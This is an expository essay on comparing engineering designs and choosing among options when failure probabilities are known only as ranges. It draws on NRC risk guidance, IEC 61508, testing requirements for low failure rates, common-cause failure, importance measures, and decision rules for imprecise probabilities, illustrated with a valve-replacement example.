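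The operator compares these guidelines with the mean of the distribution obtained by carrying the input uncertainty through the plant model. In *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) give several reasons for using the mean. It is simple, it partly reflects the uncertainty because a long upper tail pulls it up, and the NRC intended its safety goals for comparison with means. They add that in typical assessments the mean lies at about the 70th to 80th percentile, so if a plant's mean equals the limit, there is still a 20% to 30% probability that the true frequency exceeds it. Using the mean is therefore often about as cautious as using a 70% limit.

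The NRC considers safety margins and independent layers of protection as well as the mean, and it treats the guideline values as approximate. Operators must identify reasonable alternative assumptions that would make the result worse and show that the change would generally remain acceptable under them. This amounts to checking an upper bound over a set of models. The risk figures leave out influences that have no accepted method of calculation, such as how well the plant's organisation works. These rules may change. *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety (ACRS), describes a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations.

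A mean can also be too low if the analyst averages before squaring, as with the two channels from one batch. In an example from Drouin and colleagues, two parallel valves share one unknown failure probability with a mean of 0.0015. Squaring that mean gives 2.3 joint failures per million demands instead of the correct 6.0, so the pair would appear to meet a limit of 5 per million when it does not. The same error can remove a combination of failures from the analysis, since programs commonly discard combinations whose calculated frequency falls below a cutoff.

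An analyst who has only a set of distributions can still apply a rule about means by using the highest mean in the set. For the pump, the highest mean in the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 1 is 0.001, so the pump meets the limit of 0.002.

The European Food Safety Authority's 2018 guidance on uncertainty analysis allows assessors to calculate with bounds on probabilities instead of complete distributions. Suppose they are at least 95% sure that people's daily intake of a substance is below 2 mg, and at least 97% sure that the harmful dose is above 5 mg. The chance that at least one of these statements is false is at most 5% + 3% = 8%, so they can be at least 92% sure that intake is below the harmful dose, whatever the dependence between the two. The method does not require a mean, but each statement the assessors combine lowers the confidence they can claim.

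### Adding up the limits of components

Adding 95% upper limits for many components gives a system figure whose confidence level can be far above or below 95%. Suppose a system needs all ten of its pumps to start, and their 95% limits are added together. If the test records are independent, the probability that all ten limits hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. But the total can still be a correct upper limit when one pump's limit is too low, because the other pumps' failure probabilities may be below their limits.

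If each pump has had 1,000 clean demands, the probability of all ten clean records is approximately

exp(−1,000p₁) × exp(−1,000p₂) × … × exp(−1,000p₁₀) = exp(−1,000 × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀)).

The chance that all ten pumps have clean records depends only on the sum of their failure probabilities, which is close to the system's failure probability when the pumps fail independently. This chance falls to 5% when the sum is 0.003, so the system's 95% limit is 0.003, the same as for a single pump. Adding the ten separate limits gives 0.03, which is ten times too high. The analyst would call 0.03 a 95% limit, although a sum above 0.03 would produce ten clean records less than once in ten trillion times.

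If the ten pumps are instead identical and share one record of 1,000 demands without a failure, the system's failure probability is about 10p, and 0.03 is the correct 95% limit. The analyst therefore has to know whether the components have separate records or a shared one.

Adding limits can also produce a figure that is too low. Suppose each component has a 4% chance of a hidden design flaw. With the flaw it fails with probability 0.01, and without it with probability 0.0001. The 95% limit for each component is 0.0001, because the flaw is rarer than 5%. For ten components the limits add up to 0.001, but the true total is that low only if none of them has the flaw. If the flaws occur independently, the chance of this is 66% for ten components and 13% for fifty. Means do not have this problem. Each component's mean is about 0.0005, most of it due to the possible flaw, and the mean for ten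 components is ten times that. The NRC lets operators add the mean risks from different hazards, such as fires and floods, on the grounds that the hazards are independent, but means add correctly even for dependent quantities.

Boiteau and colleagues compared the two IEC methods of allowing for uncertainty on three systems. In the simplest, two level sensors must both work to detect a high level in a tank. The pair meets SIL 2 with average failure rates, but only SIL 1 with either method. The table shows how much the two methods raised the calculated failure probability of the other systems, compared with using average rates.

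| System | 70% limit on each component | 90% value for the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Two redundant level sensors | 154% higher | 123% higher |
| Pressure protection, with three sensors and two valves | 19% higher | 35% higher |

In the pressure system, 70% limits on the components give a lower figure than the 90% value for the whole system, so a designer who used them could not claim 90% confidence for the system. Boiteau and colleagues conclude that the 70% limits are the more pessimistic method when data are scarce, as for the level sensors (one recorded failure in 561,000 hours), and the less pessimistic method when data are plentiful.

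The first half of that conclusion may depend largely on their choice of distribution. They centred each sensor's distribution on the observed failure rate, which puts its 90% value at about 4.0 failures per million hours. That is below both the sensor's 70% confidence limit of 4.35 and its classical 90% limit of 6.9. If the distribution had matched the classical limits, the 90% method could well have been the more pessimistic one for the sensors too.

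### The cost of closing the gap by testing

When the limit lies between the bounds, more testing may lower the upper bound enough to meet it, and the amount needed can be small. Suppose the limit for the two redundant channels is 100 joint failures per million demands. With the common-cause share from the records, the upper bound is 126, so the comparison is undecided. If each channel's upper value of 0.001 is a 95% limit from 2,995 demands without a failure, about 800 more without a failure would lower it to 0.00079. The pair's upper bound would then be 99, which meets the limit.

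Very low limits require much longer failure-free records. Ladkin and Littlewood tabulate the record needed, which is about 3 divided by the limit for 95% confidence and 4.6 divided by the limit for 99%. The last row of the table below extends their rule to 10⁻⁹ per hour, the figure that aviation authorities associate with catastrophic failures of aircraft systems.

| Limit | Clean record for 95% confidence | Clean record for 99% confidence | Time for one unit at 95% |
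|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands | 3.4 years at one demand an hour |
| 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million hours | 4.6 million hours | 340 years |
| 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300 million hours | 460 million hours | 34,000 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours | 340,000 years |

Testing 1,000 units side by side would reduce the last figure to 340 years. Even then, equipment that only just met the limit would have a 95% chance of failing at least once during the test. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate about 1/28 of the limit.

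Ladkin and Littlewood name two papers from 1993 as the standard works on this problem. In one, Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that building the system from redundant versions does not avoid the testing. Suppose two teams write separate versions of a program, and tests show that each fails in a given hour with probability at most 10⁻⁵. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour with probability at most 10⁻¹⁰, well within a limit of 10⁻⁹. But someone has to show that the versions rarely fail together, and showing by testing that their joint failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour still takes about 3 billion hours.

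The other paper, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, used Bayesian inference. An assessor with little prior information who sees a system run for some time without failure should give it about an even chance of running that long again. To give a system an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, the assessor must therefore already have seen it do so for about a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence from design diversity, good development practice and the record of similar products, and concluded that it helps but is far too weak to support such claims.

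Tests of realistic length hardly distinguish between very low failure rates. Suppose an assessor is undecided between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per hour. A run of 100,000 hours (more than eleven years) without failures has a probability of 0.990 at the higher rate and 0.9999 at the lower one. Such a run raises the odds of the lower rate by only about 1%, so nearly all the assessor's confidence in that rate must come from other evidence.

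IEC 61508 recommends development methods for the software in a safety function, but does not require designers to demonstrate by testing that the software meets the function's failure limit. Ladkin and Littlewood think such demonstrations should be routine, but know of very few adequate ones. They also say that assessors usually need both statistical evidence and knowledge of how the software works inside, because either alone is rarely enough.

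Large fleets can accumulate enough operation to test some low limits. Zhao and colleagues take the American rate for human drivers in 2013, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as the limit for automated cars. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence. Conservative Bayesian inference requires 69 million if the assessor was 90% sure beforehand that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if only 10% sure. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover the 275 million miles in less than seven months. But 10,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to reach 3 billion hours.

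The mileage counts in full only if the cars stay the same, but developers update their software during testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple, separate safety system might keep a car's overall failure rate roughly constant through the updates, but they offer this only as a first approximation. If a fatal crash leads to a redesign, earlier miles may no longer count as evidence about the new version.

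## Comparing two designs

Comparing two designs, unlike checking one against a limit, involves two uncertain figures. The same unknowns often affect both, because engineers tend to compare variants that share many parts. The two ranges can then overlap even though one design is better whatever the true values are. An assumption in the model can also be the only reason the ranges are far apart.

### Interval comparison and difference comparison

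In *Comparing system reliabilities with ill-known probabilities*, Yu, Destercke and colleagues (2016) use p for the probability that a component works, so higher figures are better. They assume that the systems are monotone and that components fail independently. In their example, system 1 has two components in series, which work with probabilities p₁, between 0.7 and 0.9, and p₂, between 0.8 and 1. System 2 has the same two components and a third in series with them, which works with probability p₃, between 0.8 and 0.9. Multiplying the bounds gives a reliability of 0.56 to 0.90 for system 1 and 0.448 to 0.81 for system 2.

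An interval comparison calls one system better only if its worst value beats the other's best value. Here 0.56 is below 0.81, so the question stays open. But system 2 reaches 0.81 only if p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 1, and system 1 would then have a reliability of 0.90. A difference comparison takes this into account by using the same values for both systems:

p₁p₂ − p₁p₂p₃ = p₁p₂(1 − p₃).

The smallest value of this difference is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.056, and the largest is 0.9 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.18. System 1 is therefore better by at least 0.056 for all values of the unknowns within their ranges. Subtracting the two systems' ranges without accounting for their common parts would give a difference between −0.25 and 0.45.

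Modifications to an existing system are a common case of this kind. Suppose a valve's failure probability is between 0.0001 and 0.001, and a better seal halves it. The improved valve's range, 0.00005 to 0.0005, overlaps the old one, but the improved valve is better whatever the true probability is. Toppila and Salo (2016), in *Selection of risk reduction portfolios under interval-valued probabilities*, therefore model an improvement as a factor that multiplies the original probability. If the improved component had a separate range, the calculation could make an improvement look harmful.

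A difference comparison depends on the assumption that the common parts behave alike in both designs. If the third component in system 2 is a filter that keeps grit out of the other two, then p₁ and p₂ might be 0.9 and 0.98 with the filter but only 0.7 and 0.8 without it. System 2 would then have a reliability of 0.79 and system 1 only 0.56. The same problem arises with Huseby and Dahl's capacitor, which looks irrelevant in the diagram but prolongs the life of the unit it protects.

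If the common parts behave alike in both systems, system 2 can work only when system 1 does, so it is never more reliable, regardless of how the failures are related. But the margin of 0.056 depends on the failures being independent, since the two systems could be equally reliable if the third component failed only when one of the others had also failed.

### When checking the end points is enough

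Yu and colleagues prove that if system 1 is better in an interval comparison, it is also better in a difference comparison, because system 1 is never below its lowest value and system 2 is never above its highest. An analyst can therefore start with the interval comparison, which takes only one calculation for each bound, and do the harder difference comparison if the ranges overlap.

If the two systems have no component type in common, the comparisons always agree. System 1 can then be at its worst while system 2 is at its best, so the smallest difference is the gap between those two values.

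If a component type occurs in both systems but at most once in each, the difference is linear in that component's probability, so its smallest value lies at one end of the range. With k such types, the analyst may have to check 2ᵏ combinations of endpoints, which is 1,024 for ten types and about a million for twenty. Which end gives the smallest difference can depend on the other components. For example, if system 1 has components 1 and 2 in series and system 2 has components 3 and 2 in series, the difference is p₂(p₁ − p₃). With p₁ = 0.8 and p₃ = 0.7, the difference is smallest at the lowest p₂, but with p₃ = 0.9 it is smallest at the highest.

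When a shared type occurs more than once in at least one system, finding the smallest difference is in general NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. The smallest difference may also lie inside the range rather than at either end. Yu and colleagues compare two components of one type in series with a single component of that type, so the difference is p² − p. For p between 0.4 and 0.6, this difference is −0.24 at both ends but −0.25 at p = 0.5.

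The error there is small and does not change the result of the comparison, but in other cases such an error can. Suppose every valve works with probability p. Design A works if its two valves both work or if an old backup does, and the backup works with probability 0.4. Design B works if its one valve and its controller both work, and the controller works with probability 0.99. If all failures are independent, the reliabilities are 0.4 + 0.6p² for A and 0.99p for B.

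| Probability p that a valve works | Design A | Design B | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.616 | 0.594 | A |
| 0.80 | 0.784 | 0.792 | B |
| 0.98 | 0.976 | 0.970 | A |

An analyst who knows that p lies between 0.6 and 0.98 and checks only the endpoints will wrongly conclude that A is always better. With one repeated component type, plotting the difference between the two designs over the whole range is enough to catch the error. The computation becomes difficult only when there are many repeated types.

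Toppila and Salo avoid the problem by giving every failure event its own probability, so that no variable is squared. The extremes of the difference between the designs then lie at the ends of the ranges. Their program first calculates a quick bound on the difference. If that bound doesn't determine the sign, the program fixes one probability at its lower and then its upper end and recalculates the bound for each case.

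Allowing components to have separate values makes the result less precise if the components are in fact alike. When two components in series are compared with a single component, letting the two differ widens the range of the difference from between −0.25 and −0.24 to between −0.36 and −0.16. A conclusion that holds across the wider range holds whether or not the components are alike, because the wider range contains the narrower one.

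### Separated ranges that mislead

Both comparisons assume that the system model is correct. Suppose a designer can use either two redundant channels, each with a failure probability between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, or a single unit with a failure probability between 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵. If the channels fail independently, the pair fails with probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. The pair's highest failure probability is a tenth of the single unit's lowest, so the pair is better on an interval comparison, and further testing of the components seems unnecessary.

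That verdict depends on the common-cause share, the fraction of a channel's failures that strike both channels.

| Common-cause share | Pair fails with probability | Comparison with the single unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ | Pair always better |
| 0.005 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 6 × 10⁻⁶ | Pair always better |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Open |
| 0.6 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁴ | Single unit always better |

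At a share of 0.1, the pair loses its advantage, and its upper bound is twice that of the single unit. The comparison no longer clearly favours the pair once the share exceeds about 0.009.

To show that the share is below 0.009 using the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2, the analyst would need about 220 recorded channel failures, none of them shared. A channel that fails at most once in 1,000 demands would take at least 220,000 demands, on average, to produce that many. *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems*, a study of the Norwegian oil and gas industry, points out that analysts often simply assume a share, and that few people outside the nuclear industry have investigated the actual failures.

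An easy safeguard is to repeat the comparison under several assumptions about dependence, as *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) does for the failure of a pressure tank. It assumes independence throughout, a mixture of known and unknown dependence, and unknown dependence throughout. For the two channels, unknown dependence gives an upper bound of 10⁻³, which does not settle the comparison. The analyst can then find the common-cause share at which the result changes and check whether the evidence rules out that share.

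### Ranking by upper bound or by average

When neither comparison settles which design is safer, analysts often reduce each range to one number, and the result can depend on the number they choose. Suppose design A has a failure probability between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, design B has one between 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻⁴, and the two share no parts. B has the lower upper bound, 0.0009 against 0.001. But if every value in each range is equally likely, A has the lower average, 0.0005 against 0.0007, and a 70% chance of having the lower failure probability.

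Ranking by upper bound ignores how reliable A might be, and here it favors B only because B's upper bound is a tenth lower than A's. If A's 0.001 is a 95% confidence limit from 2,995 demands without failure, about 335 more without failure would bring the limit below B's 0.0009 and reverse the ranking.

The average depends on a distribution that the ranges don't give. An analyst who thinks there is a 90% chance that A is at the top of its range and a 10% chance that it is at the bottom gets an average of 0.0009, which is at least as bad as any average for B. The two regulatory traditions could also lead to different conclusions about such a pair, since assessors who follow IEC 61508 often work with upper confidence limits while the NRC compares means.

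A third approach scores each pair of ranges. In *A New Interval Comparison Relation and Application in Interval Number Programming*, Jiang, Han and Li propose a score for how much better one interval is than another, for any two intervals. But a score calculated only from the ends of two ranges can't account for shared components. The ranges 0.56 to 0.90 and 0.448 to 0.81 would get the same score whether the systems share two components, so that system 1 is always better, or share none, so that either may be better.

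### Comparing failure times directly

An analyst with test records of component failure times can compare the lifetimes of two systems without first estimating any failure rate. Coolen and Al-nefaiee, in *Nonparametric predictive inference for failure times of systems with exchangeable components*, do this by extending the predictive method that gave the standby pump its bounds of 0 and 1/1,001 so that it covers whole systems. They describe each system by its signature, a list of the probabilities that the system fails at the first component failure, at the second, and so on. A series system of four components has the signature (1, 0, 0, 0), and a parallel one has (0, 0, 0, 1).

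When both systems use the same type of component, the signatures alone may settle the comparison. Coolen and Al-nefaiee's system C has the signature (0, 1/3, 2/3, 0) and their system E has (0, 2/3, 1/3, 0). C tends to withstand more component failures, so it is at least as likely as E to survive to any given time, whatever the component lifetimes are. Comparing the bounds on survival probability would not settle the choice, because the intervals overlap. After a test of four components, the probability of surviving to a time between the first and second test failures is 0.67 to 0.88 for C and 0.59 to 0.83 for E.

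System D, with the signature (1/4, 1/4, 1/2, 0), is harder to compare with E, because D is more likely than E to fail at the first component failure but also more likely to last until the third. If both systems use the same type of component, the probability that D fails before E is about 0.52, so they are almost equally good. We can calculate this probability without test data, because every order in which the eight components might fail is equally likely.

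If D and E use different types of component, the data matter. Coolen and Al-nefaiee suppose that three components of D's type and two of E's have been tested, and calculate bounds for each of the ten possible orders of failure, three of which are shown below.

| Types of the tested components, in order of failure | Probability that D fails before E |
|---|---|
| D, D, D, E, E | 0.548 to 1 |
| D, E, D, E, D | 0.257 to 0.781 |
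| E, E, D, D, D | 0 to 0.466 |

Of the ten possible orders, only the two extreme ones put the whole probability range on one side of one half. With the other eight, five tests can't show which system is more likely to last longer.

The method uses only the order of the test times. Coolen and Al-nefaiee simulated 30 failure times for each type of component, and the bounds hardly changed when they raised the longest D time from 1.425 to 3.425. This protects the result against a single odd measurement, but an engineer may care a great deal whether a system lasts twice as long. The analyst can account for this by asking whether one system outlasts the other by a stated margin, which only requires adding the margin to one set of test times. Coolen and Al-nefaiee also warn that finding the best of three or more systems needs a separate calculation, because pairwise bounds can't simply be combined.

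### Ranking components by importance

Designers also compare the components of a single system to decide which to improve first. They use importance measures, such as the Fussell-Vesely importance, which is the share of the system's failure probability that comes from combinations of failures involving a given component. The importances of all the components depend on the same unknown probabilities, so a difference comparison is the natural way to rank them.

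Toppila and Salo (2012), in *Prioritizing Failure Events in Fault Tree Analysis Using Interval-valued Probability Estimates*, rank one component above another only if it is at least as important at every value in the probability ranges and more important at some. In their example, a seven-component system fails when component 1 or 2 fails, component 3 or 4 fails, and either component 7 fails or 5 and 6 both do. If every failure probability is 0.02, component 7 has an importance of 0.98, components 1 to 4 have 0.5 each, and components 5 and 6 have 0.02 each.

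Now let each of the failure probabilities q₁ to q₇ lie anywhere between 0.01 and 0.03. Component 1 ranks above component 5 as long as q₁q₇ exceeds q₂q₅q₆. In the worst case, q₁q₇ is 0.01² = 0.0001 and q₂q₅q₆ is 0.03³ = 0.000027, so the ranking holds. Toppila and Salo say in their slides that all rankings are lost when the range is 0.01 to 0.04, but by their formula this ranking holds until the upper end reaches about 0.046. Even then, component 7 ranks above component 5 because q₇ is larger than q₅q₆.

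Real data can produce a much less complete ranking. Toppila and Salo applied the method to a reactor's residual heat removal system, which has 31 possible failure events and 147 minimal combinations of them that disable it. With 90% confidence intervals for the probabilities, they could rank few events. The events in fifth and twelfth place on the usual list have importances of 0.0586 and 0.0052, an elevenfold difference, but neither ranks above the other once the intervals are taken into account.

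In *Imprecise System Reliability and Component Importance Based on Survival Signature*, Feng, Patelli and colleagues (2016) calculate a separate range for each component's importance at each point in time, where importance is the difference the component makes to the system's chance of surviving. In their model of a hydroelectric plant with exact inputs, the control gate scores 0.883 at one early moment, the main circuit breaker 0.869, the transformers 0.266, and everything else less than 0.15. The plant needs both the gate and the breaker, so their order depends only on which is more likely to have failed, and modest uncertainty about either can reverse it. As with other interval comparisons, the separate ranges can overlap even if one component is more important at every possible value of the inputs.

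Importance rankings have another weakness, which remains even with exact data. Suppose two parallel pairs are in series, each of the four components works half the time, and the designer can afford to make two of them perfect. By symmetry, all four are equally important. But improving one in each pair makes the system perfect, while improving both in the same pair leaves it failing a quarter of the time. Toppila and Salo therefore compare whole packages of improvements in their 2016 paper. They discard a package if another is at least as good for all values in the ranges and better for some.

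They tried this on the same heat removal system, where each improvement eliminates one failure event, and repeated it with intervals half as wide.

| Improvements allowed | Possible packages | Left with the original intervals | Left with half-width intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 465 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 4,495 | 21 | 5 |
| 4 | 31,465 | 58 | 7 |
| 5 | 169,911 | 133 | 8 |

With five improvements allowed, the bounds alone exclude more than 99.9% of the packages. When the budget allows three, four or five improvements, every remaining package includes the event with the highest importance, so the operator can eliminate that event without waiting for better data. With five improvements, 15 events appear in at least one remaining package, although the importance ranking had left only five candidates for first place. Toppila and Salo recommend gathering better data on events that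 appear in some remaining packages but not in others. Narrower intervals that lie inside the old ones can't bring an excluded package back.

### A checklist for deciding whether the bounds suffice

1. Are the two ranges of the same kind? Two equally good pumps with the same test record will look different if one maker quotes a 70% confidence limit and the other a 95% limit.

2. Which parts do the designs have in common, and would those parts behave the same in both? If they would, compare the designs at the same values. If one design protects or strains the common parts, give them separate values in each design.

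3. Does the difference keep the same sign over the whole range? If a component type occurs more than once in a design, check the inside of the range as well as the ends.

4. At what common-cause share would the verdict change? Compare that figure with the plant's own records, or with published estimates such as Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates*, which the laboratory derives from failure reports at American reactors. If the evidence does not rule the figure out, the comparison is still open even if the ranges are far apart.

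5. Is the smallest difference large enough to matter? A design that is always better, but perhaps by only one failure in a billion demands, may not be worth a higher price.

6. If the sign changes, which unknown changes it? In the comparison p₂(p₁ − p₃), no amount of testing on component 2 will show which system is better, because p₂ affects only the size of the difference. The test budget should go to components 1 and 3.

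7. If more testing is impractical, do the upper bounds and any reasonable averages favour the same design? If they don't, the bounds do not suffice, and the choice depends on how much weight the operator gives to the worst case.

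## Choosing when the bounds leave several options open

An operator who cannot tell which option is cheapest still has to choose, because doing nothing is also a choice. There are several rules for choosing with a set of probability distributions, and they can be compared on a single case.

A chemical plant will need its emergency valve once before the plant closes. If the valve fails, the accident costs £1 billion. The valve's failure probability lies between 0.0001 and 0.01, so the expected accident cost is £x million, where x lies between 0.1 and 10. The operator has five options.

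| Option | Expected cost, £ million | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the plant as it is | x | 0.1 | 10 |
| Add an alarm | x + 0.5 | 0.6 | 10.5 |
| Repair the valve partially | 2.5 + 0.4x | 2.54 | 6.5 |
| Replace the valve | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shut the plant down | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The alarm would sound too late for anyone to act, so it removes none of the risk. The partial repair removes 60% of the risk, while replacement and shutdown each remove all of it.

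### The rules applied to the plant

Interval dominance extends the interval comparison to a whole list by dropping any option whose lowest expected cost is above another option's highest. Replacement has an expected cost of at most 4, and the shutdown's lowest is above 4, so the shutdown is dropped. The other options could all have an expected cost of 4 or less, so they stay.

Maximality applies the difference comparison to a list, dropping an option if some rival is cheaper at every x. Leaving the plant alone is always 0.5 cheaper than adding the alarm, so maximality drops the alarm too. Partial repair stays because neither rival is cheaper at every x. It is cheaper than leaving the plant alone when x is above 4.17 and cheaper than replacement when x is below 3.75.

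E-admissibility, the rule Levi favoured, keeps an option only if it is the best at some value of x. Partial repair would be best only if x were both above 4.17 and below 3.75, which is impossible, so the rule eliminates it. The remaining options are to leave the plant alone or replace the valve.

The least worst expected cost rule (often called Γ-minimax) uses only the last column of the table and selects the option with the smallest figure, replacement, at 4.

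A rule named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz takes a weighted average of each option's highest and lowest costs. If the highest gets weight w and the lowest 1 − w, the operator leaves the plant alone when w is below 0.39 and replaces the valve when it is above. No cost in the table falls as x rises, so choosing w amounts to choosing a single value of x, 0.1 + 9.9w, and calculating every cost there.

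Troffaes (2007) proves in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* that every E-admissible option is maximal and every maximal option survives interval dominance. The interval check is quicker, so it can come before the other two rules.

The least-worst choice is always maximal but need not be E-admissible. In an example from Troffaes, a coin lands heads with probability between 0.28 and 0.70. One of the six options pays 2.35 on either outcome, and it has the highest worst-case expected payoff. Another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a third pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads. Choosing at random between these last two, with probability 0.8 for the former and 0.2 for the latter, gives an expected payoff of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails. The option that pays 2.35 is therefore not the best under any probability of heads, so it is not E-admissible.

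The same argument counts against partial repair. An operator who draws lots, with a 40% chance of leaving the plant alone and a 60% chance of replacing the valve, has an expected cost of 2.4 + 0.4x, which is 0.1 less than partial repair at every x. Few regulators would let an operator make this decision by lottery, and *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) admits random mixtures only if the analyst lists them as options, since health services often cannot randomise their strategies. But an operator with ten such plants can replace six valves and leave four, without a lottery, at the same average cost per plant.

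Minimax regret, another common rule, picks partial repair, the option that E-admissibility removes. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) lists it with the worst-case rule as a way to choose among options that no rival dominates, and describes that choice as the hard part of deciding under uncertainty. Regret is the amount by which an option costs more than the cheapest one at the true x. The largest possible regret is 6 for leaving the plant alone, 3.9 for replacement and 2.5 for partial repair. An operator who fears having to explain a large mistake may reasonably choose partial repair, though it is certain not to be the cheapest option.

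### The break-even value

The choice between leaving the valve and replacing it depends only on whether x is above or below 4, which corresponds to a failure probability of 0.004. An engineer can judge this much more easily than the failure probability itself.

Narrowing the range settles the choice only if the new range excludes the break-even value. A study that narrowed x to between 3 and 5 would remove four-fifths of the uncertainty but leave both options open, although a wrong choice would cost at most £1 million. A study that narrowed x less, to between 0.1 and 3.9, would settle the choice.

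The operator is comparing expected costs, so the relevant figure from a test is the upper probability that the valve fails on its next demand. Under the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2, 499 test demands without a failure would bring that probability down to 2/501, just below 0.004. A valve that fails once in 10,000 demands would pass this test 95% of the time, and one that fails once in 1,000 would pass 61% of the time. A single failure in the test would leave the choice unsettled.

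Some analysts start from a best guess and ask how wrong it could be before their choice would change. If the engineers' best guess for x is 1, leaving the plant alone stays the cheapest option until x reaches four times that guess. Information-gap theory builds on this idea by ranking options by how much error they can tolerate. *Robust decision-making under severe uncertainty for conservation management* applies the theory to the endangered Sumatran rhino, examining how much uncertainty managers could tolerate before their decision would change.

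### What more evidence is worth

Suppose a study could reveal x exactly before the operator decides. An operator who would otherwise replace the valve saves 4 − x if x is below 4, which is at most £3.9 million, and nothing if it is above. An operator who would otherwise leave the plant alone saves x − 4 if x is above 4, up to £6 million. The 499 test demands, at £1,000 each, would cost about £0.5 million, so they could easily be worth doing.

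Iskandar distinguishes two ways to price such a study. The first calculates the ordinary value of information for each distribution in the set and reports the range. If the analyst thinks x is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10, the best choice now is replacement, which costs £4 million. After the study, the operator would pay £0.1 million half the time and £4 million the other half, an average of £2.05 million, so the study is worth £1.95 million. If the analyst is sure of x, the study is worth nothing. Over all distributions for x between 0.1 and 10, the value runs from 0 to £2.36 million, so no single distribution would justify paying more than that. The maximum occurs when the average of x equals the break-even value and the analyst expects x to be at one extreme or the other.

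The other way is to ask what the study is worth to someone who follows a particular rule. Under the least-worst-cost rule, the study has no value here. Replacement guarantees a cost of 4, and after the study the worst possible cost is still 4, because x may turn out to be high. An operator who follows this rule strictly would pay nothing for a study that might save £3.9 million.

The rule can also overvalue a study. Suppose cracks in a pipe come from either vibration or corrosion, the probability of vibration lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the budget covers treatment for only one cause. Treating the right cause saves £25,000. Whichever treatment the operator picks, the lowest expected saving is £10,000, while a reliable diagnosis would guarantee £25,000. The rule therefore values the diagnosis at £15,000. At any single probability in the range, the diagnosis is worth between £10,000 and £12,500.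 Iskandar proves that the worst-case value can exceed every value obtained from a single probability, and concludes that analysts should report both figures and choose the rule before they see the results.

### When the rules name no single option

Critics object that a decision rule should pick one option rather than return a shortlist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jon Williamson argues that imprecise probabilities lead to paralysis, since someone who knows nothing about a coin cannot compare a bet on heads with a bet on tails. The encyclopedia replies that the theory aims to represent exactly this indecision. Indecision differs from indifference because a small improvement to one option settles the choice for someone who is indifferent but not for someone who is undecided. If the supplier took £0.1 million off the price of the valve, leaving the plant alone would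 still be cheaper for every x below 3.9, and the operator would still be undecided.

That is a fair defence of the theory, but it does not help the operator much. The plant runs as it is until the operator decides, so delaying amounts to choosing the first option in the table. An assessment that ends with a shortlist should state what happens by default and how long a delay is acceptable.

Most operators will therefore need a further rule. They might apply the worst-case rule to the E-admissible options, as Levi allowed, and would then replace the valve. Cattaneo's objection that a further rule brings back arbitrariness applies to the plant too. The weighted rule switches from leaving the valve to replacing it when w passes 0.39, and nobody can show that 0.45 is a better weight than 0.35.

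The arbitrariness is limited, because no value of w and no reasonable second rule brings back the alarm or the shutdown. Cattaneo also accepts that the shortlist rules usefully describe how robust an ordinary Bayesian analysis is. If only one option remains, it is the best under every distribution in the set, and no second rule is needed.

*Decision analysis with indeterminate or incoherent probabilities* (Nau, 1989) offers a less arbitrary way to break ties. The decision-maker gives several nested ranges, each weighted by confidence, and ranks the options by how close each comes to being preferred. Suppose the engineers are nearly certain that x lies between 0.1 and 10 and fairly confident that it lies between 0.5 and 3. On the narrower range, leaving the plant alone is the only E-admissible option, and replacement becomes E-admissible only when the range extends above 4. The operator can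 then see how much confidence the cheaper choice requires. The weights are still judgements, but they are about the valve, so engineers can use evidence to argue about them.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues that there is no acceptable rule for choosing with imprecise probabilities. He considers two bets on something like rain tomorrow, offered one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Accepting both guarantees a $5 gain, so refusing both is a mistake.

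Someone with a single probability of rain never makes the mistake of refusing both bets. They accept A if the probability is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions. But if the probability is given only as a range from 10% to 80%, each bet has a positive expected value at one end of the range and a negative one at the other. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore allow a person to refuse each bet, and the worst-case rule requires it when applied to each bet on its own.

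This could happen with the cracked pipe. Suppose now that the probability of vibration lies between 10% and 80%, that the operator can afford both treatments, and that each costs £10,000 and saves £25,000 if it addresses the true cause. These are Elga's bets in thousands of pounds. An operator who assesses the treatments in separate meetings, and declines each because it might not pay off, loses £25,000 to the cracks when spending £20,000 on both treatments would certainly have prevented them.

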